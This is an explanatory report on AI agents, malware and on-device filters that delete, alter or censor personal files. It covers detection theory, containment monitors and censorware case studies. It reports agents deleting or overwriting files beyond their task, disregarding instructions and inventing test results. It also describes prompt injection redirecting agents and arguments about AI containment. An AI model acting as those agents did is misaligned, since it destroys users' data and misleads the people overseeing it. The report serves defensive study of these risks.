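# AI Software That Deletes or Censors Information on Personal Devices: Detection and Containment

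## What deletion, censorship and malware mean on a personal device

Artificial intelligence (AI) software can delete, change, hide or block information on people's own computers and phones. An owner may find files missing, different words in a letter, or a picture that will not open. An attacker may have planted the software, the owner may have installed it to tidy a folder, or it may have come preinstalled on the device. Security engineers have spent decades learning to find, stop and remove computer viruses, but it is an open question how much of that practice works against this kind of software.

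Malware here means software that acts on a device against its user's interests and without valid consent. The US standards body NIST defines it more narrowly in *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013), as a program that someone covertly inserts into another program, intending to destroy data or otherwise compromise the victim's data or system. Much of the software that deletes people's files falls outside that definition because it is neither covert nor meant to cause harm. Censorship on a device means stopping a person from seeing, keeping or sending something because of what it contains. The usual tool is an on-device filter, a program that examines content and blocks, hides or reports it. Examining a message this way before it leaves the phone is called client-side scanning.

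### Five effects on one photograph

Take a photo of a child's birthday, saved in the Pictures folder of a laptop.

Deleting a photo at first does little more than remove it from the disk's index, a table that records which blocks hold each file's contents. On Windows disks, one bit in each file's record marks the record as in use or free, and deleting the file marks it as free, according to Portland State University's *NTFS Analysis*. On a magnetic hard disk, the picture itself stays in place until the operating system needs the space, and the slides *Empirical analysis of solid state disk data retention* (2011) note that a number of tools can recover it until then. Most laptops now have solid-state drives, which make recovery harder. The operating system sends a TRIM command identifying the blocks no longer in use, and the drive erases them when idle so that later writes are faster. According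 to *SSD Forensics*, a drive that loses power before it has finished can resume erasing on its own when power returns. Switching the laptop back on to look for the photo can therefore erase it.

Overwriting replaces the picture's data with other data, though the file may keep its name and size. MITRE's *Data Destruction*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, distinguishes this from ordinary delete commands, which often remove only the pointers to a file. Overwriting probably puts the contents beyond forensic recovery, and wipers, malware built to destroy data, use it for that reason. Some wipers write random data over arbitrary parts of the disk instead of targeting individual files, as MITRE's *Disk Wipe* describes. Ransomware encrypts or steals data and demands payment. Encryption replaces the picture with a scrambled version that the right key would restore.

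A silently altered file keeps its name and opens normally, but its content is wrong. For example, someone asks an AI editor to brighten a birthday picture, and it also redraws a face in the background. Nothing on the disk reveals the change unless an earlier copy or a record of the original survives. The best measurements of silent alteration are for documents. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 language models on long chains of edits in 52 professional domains. Even the strongest of them had corrupted 25% of the content on average after 20 interactions. The errors were sparse but severe, and no attacker was involved. Newer models have come out since that test in the spring, so the figure may have changed.

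A filter can hide or block content on display without changing the file. The phone maker HMD sells a children's phone, the Fuse, with a built-in AI classifier for nudity. HMD's *How does the HarmBlock AI function?* lists a "Screen Block" that covers content on the screen when the classifier detects nudity in it. If the classifier wrongly flagged a paddling-pool picture from the birthday, the file would still be intact, and the photo would open on another machine.

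Software that refuses to store or send a file leaves even less to examine. The same phone has a "Camera Block" that prevents the capture of such an image, so there is no file for a recovery tool to restore. If the software only refuses to send the image, the original stays on the device but the grandparents never receive it. One product can combine several of these effects. HMD's *How does HarmBlock AI detect and block nude content received or stored* explains that the Fuse also scans stored images, videos and files, deletes those in which it finds nudity, and lets the child see the names of the deleted files in an app.

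Deletion, overwriting and alteration all change the disk, but blocking the display of information or refusing to store or send it may not. When they don't, a tool that only inspects files will find nothing wrong.

### Five routes onto the device

Malware, a program made or used by an attacker, is a familiar way for information on a personal device to be deleted or censored. A virus copies itself by attaching to other programs or files and often waits for the user to open one. A worm is self-contained and spreads between machines on its own. A Trojan horse does not copy itself and is disguised as something harmless. An attacker can use AI by having a model write the program or by building the program to call a model as it runs.

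Software that users chose to run can also damage or expose their files. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands or editing files, to complete a task, and it can get the task wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 130 of them, the model did something the user did not want by pursuing the wrong goal, acting on far more files than the task required, or mishandling a tool. One agent deleted files that its user had asked it to archive. Among the reports of confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 44% involved overwriting and similar writes, 39% involved deletion, and the rest involved leaks of passwords and other secrets.

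An outsider can also turn an invited agent against its user through prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page or a project file, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) warns that text planted in a document or an app's interface can override an agent's instructions and lead to data theft or the installation of malware. The attacker does not need to put a program on the laptop first, because the agent already has legitimate access. Zhong and colleagues found this cause in only 21 of their 290 reports, which is probably an undercount because victims often do not know that their data was stolen.

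Manufacturers and states install filters openly. HMD's filter is a product that parents choose. The British government announced a broader measure on 9 September 2026 in *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws*. It will prepare legislation to make it impossible for anyone under 18 to take, view or send nude images. Filters would be on by default across the camera and third-party apps until the user proves they are an adult.

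Whether such a filter counts as malware depends on consent and on whose interests it serves, and experts disagree about both. Abelson and Anderson (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, argue that client-side scanning gives government agencies access to private content and "must be treated like wiretapping", and they expect enormous pressure to widen the list of targets. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) answers that scanning for child abuse images is at least partly for the user's own benefit, since it protects people from receiving such images unasked and can warn a child before they share one. The wiretapping argument is weaker against a filter like HMD's, which doesn't show the child's guardian even the names of deleted files. The list of targets could be widened for any filter, though, because the same software will delete whatever its classifier matches. HMD's *What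 is the purpose of the HarmBlock AI?* also concedes that the classifier "cannot guarantee 100% accuracy", and when a filter deletes what it flags, the family loses any harmless photo flagged by mistake (a false positive).

The remaining route is an AI system that does something neither its user, its maker nor an attacker asked for. This can be hard to distinguish from plain error. Zhong and colleagues count 56 reports in which a model failed to follow an explicit instruction. In 38 of them the model disregarded the instruction, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of the agent's working text during a long session; some reports involve both. Losing an instruction is a mishap, but disregarding one is harder to classify. It is also hard to classify the false accounts of events, such as invented test results, that agents gave in 11% of the reports that record how the agent reacted. These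 reports are not enough to establish whether anything like a purpose lay behind this behavior.

The table sets each route beside a classic virus. Persistence means that the program, or its influence, is still there after the first run.

| Route | Consent | Self-copying | Concealment | Persistence | Harmful effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic virus | None | Yes | Often | Yes, in infected files | Intended |
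| Attacker's AI program | None, or by trickery | Sometimes | Usually | Usually | Intended |
| Invited agent that errs | To the agent, not to the damage | No | No, but it may misreport | The agent stays, and may err again | Accidental |
| Agent redirected by injected text | To the agent, not to the attacker's orders | Not normally | Orders hide in ordinary text | While the text or the agent's memory holds them | Intended by the attacker |
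| Maker's or state's filter | From a buyer, parent or law, perhaps not the user | No | Usually announced | Yes, part of the device | Disputed |
| AI outside its instructions | To the agent, not to the conduct | Not normally | Possible | Possible | A side effect, or a means to another goal |

Most of the other rows do not involve self-copying, the trait that defines a virus. The usual methods for handling viruses run into trouble over consent. Souppaya and Scarfone had already advised organisations not to spend much time sorting malware into categories because, they argued, one set of procedures now served for all of it. That works as long as everyone agrees that the program must be removed. There is no such agreement about a lawful filter, and the owner of a useful agent may well want to keep it and correct only the mistake.

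### Why an agent can reach the photograph

An operating system decides what a program may touch mainly by which user is running it. Each file has an owner and a set of permissions. On a Mac, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025), the owner can normally read and change the file, and so can the apps that the owner runs. Permissions therefore protect the birthday photo from a flatmate's account, but not from the owner's own programs. Some apps also run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, devices and networks they can reach. Since macOS 10.15, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*, apps also need the user's consent to open files in places such as Documents, Desktop and iCloud Drive. But a command typed into the Terminal, the Mac's text window for running commands, comes under the Terminal's own privacy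 settings, as The Eclectic Light Company points out. An agent started there gets whatever consent the user has given the Terminal.

Phones separate apps more strictly. Android's *Application Sandbox* describes how the system gives every app its own user identity, so one app cannot read another's private files. Photos are a partial exception because they are stored in a shared collection, which an app can access with a storage permission.

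Agents on a computer mostly run under the looser arrangement. The model produces only text, including structured requests to read a file or run a command. An ordinary program called the harness executes those requests, applies permission rules and returns the results to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times in one session. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that agents people install on their own machines run "with the full privileges of the user who launches them". Every component of the harness has those same privileges, so nothing inside the harness contains a fault in any one of them.

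Security engineers have long held that a program should get only the access its job requires, the principle of least privilege. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) observes that practice rarely achieves it. With agents there is an understandable reason, which is that nobody can say in advance which files a task will need. Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses and found three kinds of guardrail, all of which suffer from this:

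- Rules on the harness's built-in file tools do not cover the commands that the agent runs through the system's command line.
- Filters on those commands check the wording of a command, which is a poor guide to its effect on files.
- Sandboxes block legitimate work often enough that most harnesses leave them optional or offer to rerun the command outside. Even a working sandbox does not protect the files inside it.

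Many harnesses also ask the user to approve actions one by one, and users tire of it. Some turn the requests off, which they call "YOLO mode". *AuthorityLens* (2026) analyzed what that kind of switch changes in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Full access left the outcomes that the whole system could bring about essentially unchanged, but it removed the user's veto, raising the share that the agent could bring about alone from 53% to 100%.

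Microsoft has previewed a Windows feature that gives each agent a separate account. The agent starts with little access to the user's own folders but can get permission to read and write in six of them. One of the six is Pictures, so a user who grants that permission lets the agent read and change their photos.

### What the defences look for, and what counts as evidence

Signature detection recognises a harmful program by a known pattern in its code. Souppaya and Scarfone wrote in 2013 that it could not keep up with attackers who send each victim a unique program, and they recommended using several methods together. An AI agent that wipes a folder by mistake poses a different problem, because its code is the same as when it works correctly.

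Behavioural detection is based on what a program does. MITRE's *Data Destruction* entry for industrial systems describes a typical alarm as one triggered when a single process deletes or overwrites many files within a short time. The entry makes an exception for activity by an authorised person, which is hard to apply on a home computer, where the agent acts under its owner's name. A rule like this should catch a wiper but would miss a single altered photograph.

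An integrity check computes a short code, called a hash, from a file's current contents and compares it with a stored one. It would detect the redrawn face, but it cannot distinguish changes the owner wanted from those they did not, and it does not detect a filter that hides the picture without changing the file. Sandboxes limit damage without having to detect anything. A snapshot, which is a saved state of the files, can be used to restore the photo afterwards if the photo existed when the system took the snapshot.

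Evidence on how well detection and containment work comes in several forms, which show different things. Mathematical proofs establish limits that apply to every detector, such as that none can classify every possible program correctly, but they give no failure rates for ordinary tools. Researchers who take censorship software apart can show exactly what a given version blocks and whom it notifies. Incident reports prove that a kind of loss has happened, and often how, but not how common it is. Of the 290 that Zhong and colleagues gathered, 205 came from GitHub, a site where programmers work, so they probably include few from families who lost photographs. Field reports cover only the attacks that somebody noticed and chose to publish. Laboratory tests show what an AI system can do, or will do under the testers' conditions, which may differ from ordinary use. Trials of detectors give hit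 and false-positive rates for the samples the testers picked, and trials of confinement show whether a barrier held against the attempts they made. Records of removal and recovery show whether the program stayed gone and how much of the data was recovered.

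## What can be proved about detecting and confining harmful programs

No detector can correctly classify every program as harmful or harmless. Fred Cohen (1984) gave a short proof of this for viruses in *Cure of Computer Viruses*. The result has fewer consequences for someone who wants to protect a folder of photos than people often suppose.

### Cohen's argument

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, counts any program that infects others as a virus, even if its copies evolve or do no harm. Suppose someone offers a detector, D, which reads the code of any program, always finishes, and returns either "virus" or "clean". An adversary can then write a program, P, with a copy of D inside it:

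1. P runs D on P's own code.
2. If the result is "virus", P stops and infects nothing.
3. If the result is "clean", P infects another program.

If D returns "virus", P never infects anything, so P is not a virus and D has raised a false alarm. If D returns "clean", P spreads and D has missed a virus. D is wrong in both cases regardless of how it works, so the proof applies equally to a signature scanner and an AI model that reads code. Improving D doesn't help, because the adversary can write a new P to defeat the improved version.

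Cohen thought that detecting viruses by their behaviour would have the same problem. A virus asks the operating system for the same services as any other program, and a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable software) counts as a virus under this definition when it compiles a new version of itself. Only certain inputs make it do that, so a detector would have to recognise those inputs in advance. This second argument depends heavily on the broad definition. It also concerns predicting infections, which a monitor that intervenes at the moment of infection doesn't need to do.

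Chess and White showed in *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000) that perfect detection can be impossible even for a single known virus. They describe a virus that replaces one of its own subroutines with random code each time it spreads. Each copy first runs that subroutine on itself and spreads only if the result isn't "true". For any detector an analyst writes, some version of the program contains that detector as its subroutine, which leads to Cohen's contradiction. If the detector returns "true", the program doesn't spread and so isn't a copy of the virus, but if it returns anything else, the program spreads undetected. Even an analyst who has a sample and understands it completely can't write a detector that catches every copy without also flagging some programs that aren't copies.

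Chess and White did not think this mattered much in practice. Their virus would hardly survive in the wild, and no user would complain about a false alarm on a program that refrains from spreading only because the detector flagged it. Existing scanners already give false positives on an enormous number of possible programs that will never be on anyone's computer. They considered detection acceptable if it caught every viable copy of a virus and flagged very few of the innocent programs that people actually have. They thought Cohen's theorem was useful mainly because it lets a specialist dismiss, without further study, any product claimed to detect all viruses "known and unknown".

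### Deletion, blocking and the halting problem

The proof doesn't depend on self-copying. If step 3 reads "deletes the birthday photo" instead of "infects another program", D fails in the same way.

This result also follows from a more general argument. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. This is the halting problem, and computer scientists call a question undecidable when no algorithm can answer every case of it correctly. For any program T, we can build a new program that runs T without access to the disk, then deletes the photo if and only if T finishes. A perfect detector of photo-deleting programs would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such detector can exist.

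Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to every property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. It does not cover properties of the program's text, some of which can always be checked. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting. A scanner can likewise always determine whether a file contains a particular string of bytes. Signature detection can therefore be exact about whether a signature is present, but a match is only a clue that the program is harmful.

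Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, examines which verdicts a gatekeeper could support with machine-checkable evidence. If a program violates a rule such as "never delete the photo", anyone who watches it for long enough can confirm the violation, but no method can certify every program that will never violate the rule. One of Pérez-Acle's examples, adapted to the photo, is a program that searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes and deletes the photo if it finds one. The program is harmless exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians had neither proved nor refuted when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026.

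Rules that require a program to do something are harder to check than rules that forbid something. For the rule "every request eventually gets an answer", no method can confirm every case of compliance or every case of violation. Censorship raises this problem because a message that a filter has silently dropped looks just like one that is slow to arrive. A deadline makes the rule testable, since anyone can check "delivered within a minute" by sending a message and waiting a minute.

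Real computers have finite memory, so the questions are all decidable for them in principle, but the number of possible states is too large for this to help much in practice. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 137 billion bits, and the number of states those bits can take has some 41 billion digits. A time limit on the program doesn't give a shortcut either. Pérez-Acle proved that a checker that is always right about what happens within a time limit must run for roughly the whole limit on some programs, so for those programs it saves little time over running them in a sandbox.

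These hard cases come from adversaries. When Pérez-Acle randomly generated 2.2 million programs of at most 24 instructions, about 1.6% performed the forbidden action, and a trial run of 128 steps caught all of those. The programs don't resemble anything people install, but the result still suggests that Cohen's theorem poorly explains why detectors miss an agent that deletes files by mistake, since nobody wrote the agent to contradict a detector. Such an agent is hard to catch because the same command may be right in one folder and wrong in another.

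### Can a defender contain what nobody can predict?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the halting argument to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than the most gifted people. The researchers call such a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and allows it to act otherwise. The strategy therefore needs a procedure that decides, for any program and any input, whether running the program will harm humans. They consider a program that runs an arbitrary computation and then harms humans. Deciding whether this program is harmful means deciding whether the computation finishes, which no procedure can do in every case. They also assume that a superintelligence can run any program and takes the state of the world as its input, and conclude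 that containment is incomputable.

The undecidability result is sound, but it doesn't support the paper's title. The words "allows it otherwise" in the definition of containment require a defender to allow every harmless program. A defender who refuses to run any program they don't recognise prevents the harm those programs would have done, but fails the definition by also blocking some harmless ones. The theorem rules out perfectly separating harmful programs from harmless ones, which is much more than most people mean by containment.

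The proof even assumes a working container. It requires the arbitrary computation to be harmless while it runs, and Alfonseca and colleagues justify this by saying that the machine running it "is isolated from the external world". Because the proof relies on this isolation, it can hardly show that isolation fails.

The published 2021 version is more carefully worded than the 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. Its abstract calls "total containment" impossible in principle, where the preprint had "such containment". It also says that defenders must, at best, accept an error rate that is arbitrarily small but not zero, though users of ordinary software accept much higher error rates.

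*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), distinguishes arbitrary programs from particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Likewise, engineers can verify particular programs, and have done so for an operating system. CSER also disputes the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs, since its designers could build it not to.

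That last answer is less reassuring for the agents people now install. An agent with command-line access does write and run new programs, which is largely its purpose. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that there is "no fixed program to analyze" in advance. On this point, Alfonseca and colleagues' description fits a coding agent, whether or not it is superintelligent. This gives a defender good reason not to rely on reading the agent's code beforehand, but no reason to think the defender cannot limit what the agent does.

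The owner of a laptop can prevent or undo damage from Cohen's program P without having to classify P correctly. The owner can refuse to run P because it isn't on a list of approved programs, or run it without permission to modify other programs, in which case it infects nothing whatever D returns. The owner can also let P do its damage and then restore an earlier snapshot.

Each has a drawback. Refusal shuts out useful software, though it can be more refined than a short list of approved names. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can meet all its obligations if there is a checkable set containing everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse; programs in between can go either way. The eBPF verifier, which checks extensions to an operating system's core, works this way. It admits only extensions that it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones. *On the Undecidability of Artificial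 Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar approach for AI, building systems only from operations already proved aligned. But an approved list doesn't protect against mistakes by an approved agent.

Restricting a program also makes it less useful. An agent with no access to the Pictures folder can't delete the photos in it, but it can't sort them either. Cohen concluded in 1987 that isolation was the only policy anyone could then prove safe, but called it unacceptable for people who want to benefit from each other's work. Restriction also works only if it covers every path to the files, and testing is needed to check that it does. Alfonseca and colleagues also worry that a very capable system allowed to talk to people might persuade them to let it out.

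Reversal can't undo effects outside the machine. *Parallax* (2026), which describes a system for undoing an agent's actions, lists sent emails, published messages and calls to outside services among the actions it can't undo. For example, restoring a snapshot won't help if an agent leaks the birthday photo.

### Rare harm and false alarms

Suppose a defender does use a detector and accepts some errors. How good it needs to be depends on how rare the harm is. Take a million program runs, of which ten are harmful. The detector catches 99% of harmful runs (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). The expected numbers are:

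| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful runs | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless runs | about 1,000 | about 998,990 | 999,990 |

Of about 1,010 alarms, about ten are real, so any given alarm has roughly a 1% chance of being real. Only about one in ten million runs without an alarm is harmful, so the absence of an alarm is very reliable. If the million runs are spread evenly over a thousand laptops, each owner sees about one false alarm, and at most ten owners see a real one.

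Raising the sensitivity to 100% barely changes the odds that an alarm is real. To make half the alarms real, the maker would have to cut the false-positive rate a hundredfold, to about 0.001%. A second check on each flagged run could achieve the same result. If it also caught 99% of harmful runs and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, about ten real alarms and ten false ones would remain. This holds only if the two checks err independently, and two detectors trained on similar data may well not.

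In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson made this kind of calculation for a small office that logs a million records and suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Even if a system detected every affected record and raised only one false alarm per 100,000 harmless ones, a third of its alarms would be false. Axelsson thought that operators would ignore a system well before false alarms became a large-scale nuisance, and cited studies of industrial control rooms in which people lose faith in unreliable alarms. Some computer owners show similar impatience by switching off their agents' permission requests.

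The example assumes ten harmful runs in a million, and the result is sensitive to that number. With a thousand harmful runs, about half of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Laboratory tests can measure a detector's sensitivity and false positive rate, but the base rate has to come from ordinary use, and Axelsson found figures for real intrusions hard to get. The harm from false alarms also depends on how the software responds. A thousand false alarms are an annoyance if it pauses the program and asks the owner, but if it deletes whatever it flags, it destroys about a hundred harmless things for every harmful one.

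### What a hash can settle

An integrity check avoids Cohen's problem because it examines a file's present contents and does not predict what a program will do. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters. The code for a file that contains only the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and capitalising the first letter changes that to 185f8db3. Two different files could share a code, but there are so many possible codes that an accidental match is extremely unlikely, and the designers intended deliberate matches to be infeasible to construct.

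Suppose the owner of the birthday photo stores its hash on Monday and computes it again on Friday.

| What happened in between | Friday's hash | What the owner still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The owner cropped the photo | Different | Whether this was the only change |
| An AI editor redrew a face | Different | What changed, who changed it, whether anyone wanted it |
| A wiper overwrote the file | Different | Who did it |
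| An agent deleted the file | No file to hash | Who did it, and whether anyone asked for it |
| A filter covered the photo on screen | Same | Why the photo won't display |
| A filter refused to send it | Same | Whether the grandparents ever got it |

A log of which program wrote to the file would help distinguish the crop from the redrawn face, but a log that records only the user account would show the owner's account for both changes. The check also depends on when and where the owner stored the first hash. If the editor had redrawn the face before Monday, the hashes would match. The hash should also be stored where the agent can't write, because otherwise the agent could alter it along with the photo.

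The base rate also matters here. Nearly every changed hash in a folder of documents that someone edits daily comes from an intended edit. But almost any change is suspicious in an archive of old photos that nobody edits, so a simple comparison is a strong test there. Someone who will tolerate only a few alarms should start with the archive.

For the last two rows of the table, the owner needs to test the display and delivery directly, for example by opening the same file on another machine or asking the recipient whether it arrived.

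### Judging intent and controlling effects

Calling a program malicious is a judgement about intent, which is hard to infer reliably from code or behaviour. Cohen gives the example of a virus that compresses files to save space and asks permission first. It meets the definition of a virus because it infects other programs, but it does only what its user has agreed to. An agent that wipes a folder of photos by mistake may have no bad intent, but the user still loses the photos.

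AI agents make intent harder to determine because they take instructions from text. Cohen wrote in 1987 that there is "no fundamental distinction" between information used as data and information used as a program, because the difference depends on how a system interprets it. A web page that an agent reads can serve as either. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* observes that forbidding an agent to take new instructions from what it reads would also block useful work. Training a model never to do something doesn't guarantee that it won't, because the training works only with some probability, which varies with the input and the context.

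David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, argue for enforcing limits on what an agent does rather than on what it intends. A monitor between the agent and the outside world enforces a contract that specifies which targets the agent may touch, which kinds of action it may take and how many, and where it may send results. In their example, an agent testing a client's website reads a page containing an instruction to send its findings to a stranger's address. When the agent tries to do so, the monitor blocks the request because the address isn't in the contract, regardless of why the agent made it.

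Every action the monitor allows provably satisfies the contract, even if an attacker controls the model completely, and a proof checker has verified the core of the argument. The proof assumes that every relevant action passes through the monitor before it takes effect, and that nobody has tampered with the monitor. The monitor enforces the contract as written, including any mistakes in it.

To protect the birthday photo, a contract might let an agent read the Pictures folder and save new files in a separate folder, but not delete or overwrite anything. That would stop a wiper, an agent following injected instructions and an agent making a mistake, with no need to tell them apart. The AI editor could still redraw a face, but only in a new copy, so the original would survive.

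Once the owner asks the agent to clear out duplicates, the contract has to permit some deletions, and whether a particular deletion was right depends on what the owner wanted. A cap on the number of deletions limits the damage, but a person or a program still has to judge the deletions within the cap. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) tests detectors that work from an explicit statement of the agent's intent, and describes its monitor as "an empirical approximation" even when the monitor has the complete record of what the agent did. Such judgements may be well worth having, but they bring back the error rates and the base-rate problem that the contract had avoided.

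Whoever controls the monitor also controls which effects a program can have. An owner can write rules for an agent they installed, but a filter the manufacturer built into the operating system usually runs at a lower level than anything the owner could add, so the owner's rules are never applied when the filter hides a picture.

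## Censorship software examined on computers and phones

A filter built into the operating system is hard to observe from the device itself, so most public knowledge of such filters comes from researchers who obtained a copy and reverse-engineered it. Their studies can show what a particular version looks for and what it does when it finds a match, but they rarely show how often it has censored anyone.

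### A child-safety filter with political word lists

In 2009 the Chinese government ordered that every PC sold in the country from 1 July include a program called Green Dam, with the stated aim of protecting children from harmful content on the internet. Wolchok, Yao and Halderman (2009), in *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System*, examined version 3.17, which anyone could download, and found three filters:

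- The web filter compared each address with lists of banned and trusted sites.
- The image filter reportedly looked for large areas of skin colour in online pictures, with an exception for close-ups of faces.
- The text filter watched what the user typed in other programs, looking for obscenities and for political phrases such as references to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

When its text filter found a banned word, Green Dam forcibly closed the program in which the user had typed it, presumably losing any unsaved work. The researchers did not report that Green Dam deleted stored files.

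The image filter was a forerunner of today's AI filters. It used code from OpenCV, an open-source image-recognition library, including the library's face detector. A rule based on skin colour would probably have flagged a paddling-pool photo.

The makers had scrambled the word lists without a secret key, so the researchers could read them. They also found an unscrambled file named FalunWord, which held another list, apparently meant for a more sophisticated analysis of sentences. Such lists are unusually direct evidence of a filter's purpose. OpenNet Initiative's *China's Green Dam* concluded that the program went beyond helping parents, because it could also block the kinds of political and religious content that China's national firewall blocks.

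Green Dam also made the computer less safe. Wolchok and colleagues found in less than 12 hours that any website a user visited could take control of the PC. The makers soon released a repaired version without announcing it. It was still numbered 3.17, but the researchers recognised it by its different size and hash. They found another equally serious flaw in just over an hour. Meanwhile, a filter update had added to the banned list a site with instructions for resetting Green Dam's password.

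Anyone who knew the administrator password could uninstall Green Dam. The uninstaller appeared to work, though it left some logs of what the user had done. According to Li, Chan and colleagues in *An Analysis of the Green Dam Youth Escort Software*, the plan to require the program on every new PC was suddenly dropped amid intense international media attention.

### A virus scanner that censors

North Korea's operating system, Red Star OS, has a built-in filter. Florian Grunow and Niklaus Schiess, of the German security company ERNW, analysed a copy that had reached the outside world and presented their results in Hamburg in December 2015. The system is based on a version of Linux and resembles Apple's Mac software, according to Silicon UK's *North Korean OS Tracks Users’ Files*.

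One of its programs, scnprc, appears to pose as a virus scanner, the researchers wrote on Insinuator, their company's blog. It compares files with a list of patterns and can delete any that match. The patterns the researchers found included ordinary Korean phrases. This is signature detection, the oldest anti-virus method, and whoever updates the list decides which files the program treats as viruses. Gizmodo Australia quoted the researchers as saying that the scanner's warning sound was an exact copy of one from an old Kaspersky anti-virus program, which they had confirmed by comparing checksums.

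A related program, opprc, adds a hidden mark, derived from the serial number of the computer's hard disk, to documents and pictures, including those on a plugged-in USB stick. The authorities could then trace a forbidden film or letter back through the computers that had held it. The researchers' post attributes the marking to opprc, which seems to share some code with the virus scanner, although Gizmodo Australia attributed it to the scanner itself. A marked photo would look unchanged but would fail an integrity check.

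Red Star also uses integrity checks, but against its own users. If someone changes or disables a core component, the computer shows an error or restarts, sometimes in an endless loop. An expert can get round this, as Grunow discussed in a talk in Hamburg, but most owners could not.

These findings concern Red Star's code. Grunow and Schiess (2017) later told an audience that they had never visited North Korea and that most of what they said about the country was speculation or came from other people's publications. They did not know how many people used Red Star or which patterns its scanner was using by then.

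They and their colleagues also studied the Woolim, a North Korean tablet, and found a much stricter rule. The tablet opens a media file or document only if the file was created on that same tablet or carries a digital signature from the government, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. A foreign film fails this test whatever its subject. The rule applies an idea from the theory of virus defence, the list of approved programs, to films and documents, and the state controls what is approved. It doesn't need AI or a list of banned words, and it blocks new foreign films that a pattern list could miss.

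More recent phones change what people write. In 2025 the BBC examined a phone that Daily NK, a news site based in Seoul, had smuggled out of North Korea. When a user typed "oppa", a word for an older brother that South Korean women also use for a boyfriend, the phone replaced it with "comrade". It replaced "South Korea" with "puppet state". It also took a screenshot every five minutes and stored it in a folder the user could not open. These functions are part of the phone's system software, so removing them would probably require replacing it.

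### Lists and deletions controlled from a distance

*Assessment of cybersecurity of mobile devices supporting 5G technology sold in Lithuania* (2021), by Lithuania's National Cyber Security Centre, examined phones from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei, Xiaomi and OnePlus. The country's Ministry of National Defence summarised the results as four risks. One of these, a possible conflict with freedom of speech, concerned the Xiaomi phone, a Mi 10T.

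Several of the phone's built-in apps, including its browser, regularly downloaded a file called MiAdBlacklistConfig from a server in Singapore. According to nextpit, the investigators counted 449 entries in it, including names and phrases connected with religious and political groups and social movements. SlashGear printed some of the entries, including "Free Tibet", Voice of America and the Palestine Liberation Organization. The centre concluded that the apps could use the list to block multimedia content.

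The investigators did not see the phone block anything. Tautvydas Bakšys, a researcher at the centre, told reporters that the filter was off on phones sold in Lithuania. But the phone kept receiving the lists, and he said the filter could be turned on remotely at any time without the user's knowledge.

Xiaomi replied that it did not censor its users' communications. Android Authority (2021) pointed out that this left open whether the phones could do so. The Independent's *Xiaomi phones seem to have a built-in ‘censorship’ blacklist* reported that the file may instead control advertising, for example by keeping adverts with sensitive words off the phone. The "Ad" in the file's name fits this explanation. Germany's federal office for information security also investigated and said in January 2022 that it had found no irregularities requiring further action.

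If the centre read the code correctly, a phone maker could turn an advertising filter into a political one by changing a file on a server, and few owners would notice. The evidence doesn't show that Xiaomi censored anyone in Europe. The apps came with the phone, and Lithuania's deputy defence minister advised people to get rid of their Chinese phones.

In July 2009 Amazon remotely deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindle e-readers because the company selling those editions did not own the American rights. Amazon refunded customers, but many learned of the deletion only after the books were gone. Justin Gawronski, a student, had made notes in his copy for a school assignment. The notes survived but referred to pages that no longer existed, and he sued Amazon.

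Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, apologised and called the company's handling of the problem "stupid". In a settlement, Amazon promised not to delete books remotely from Kindles in the United States except in cases such as when the customer agrees or asks for a refund, a court orders it, or a file contains malicious code. As the last exception shows, remote deletion can be a security feature. But the settlement only restricts when Amazon may use remote deletion, and a court could order the removal of a book because of its content.

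### Known pictures and new ones

An AI image filter can classify a picture that nobody has seen before, whereas word lists and signatures catch only what someone has listed in advance. The filter runs the pixels through a neural network, a mathematical function whose settings come from training on many labelled examples. The network outputs a score, say 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1 for "contains nudity". If the score exceeds a threshold chosen by the maker, other code blurs, covers or deletes the picture, or stops the camera. Lowering the threshold catches more nudity but also flags more harmless pictures, such as photos of paddling pools.

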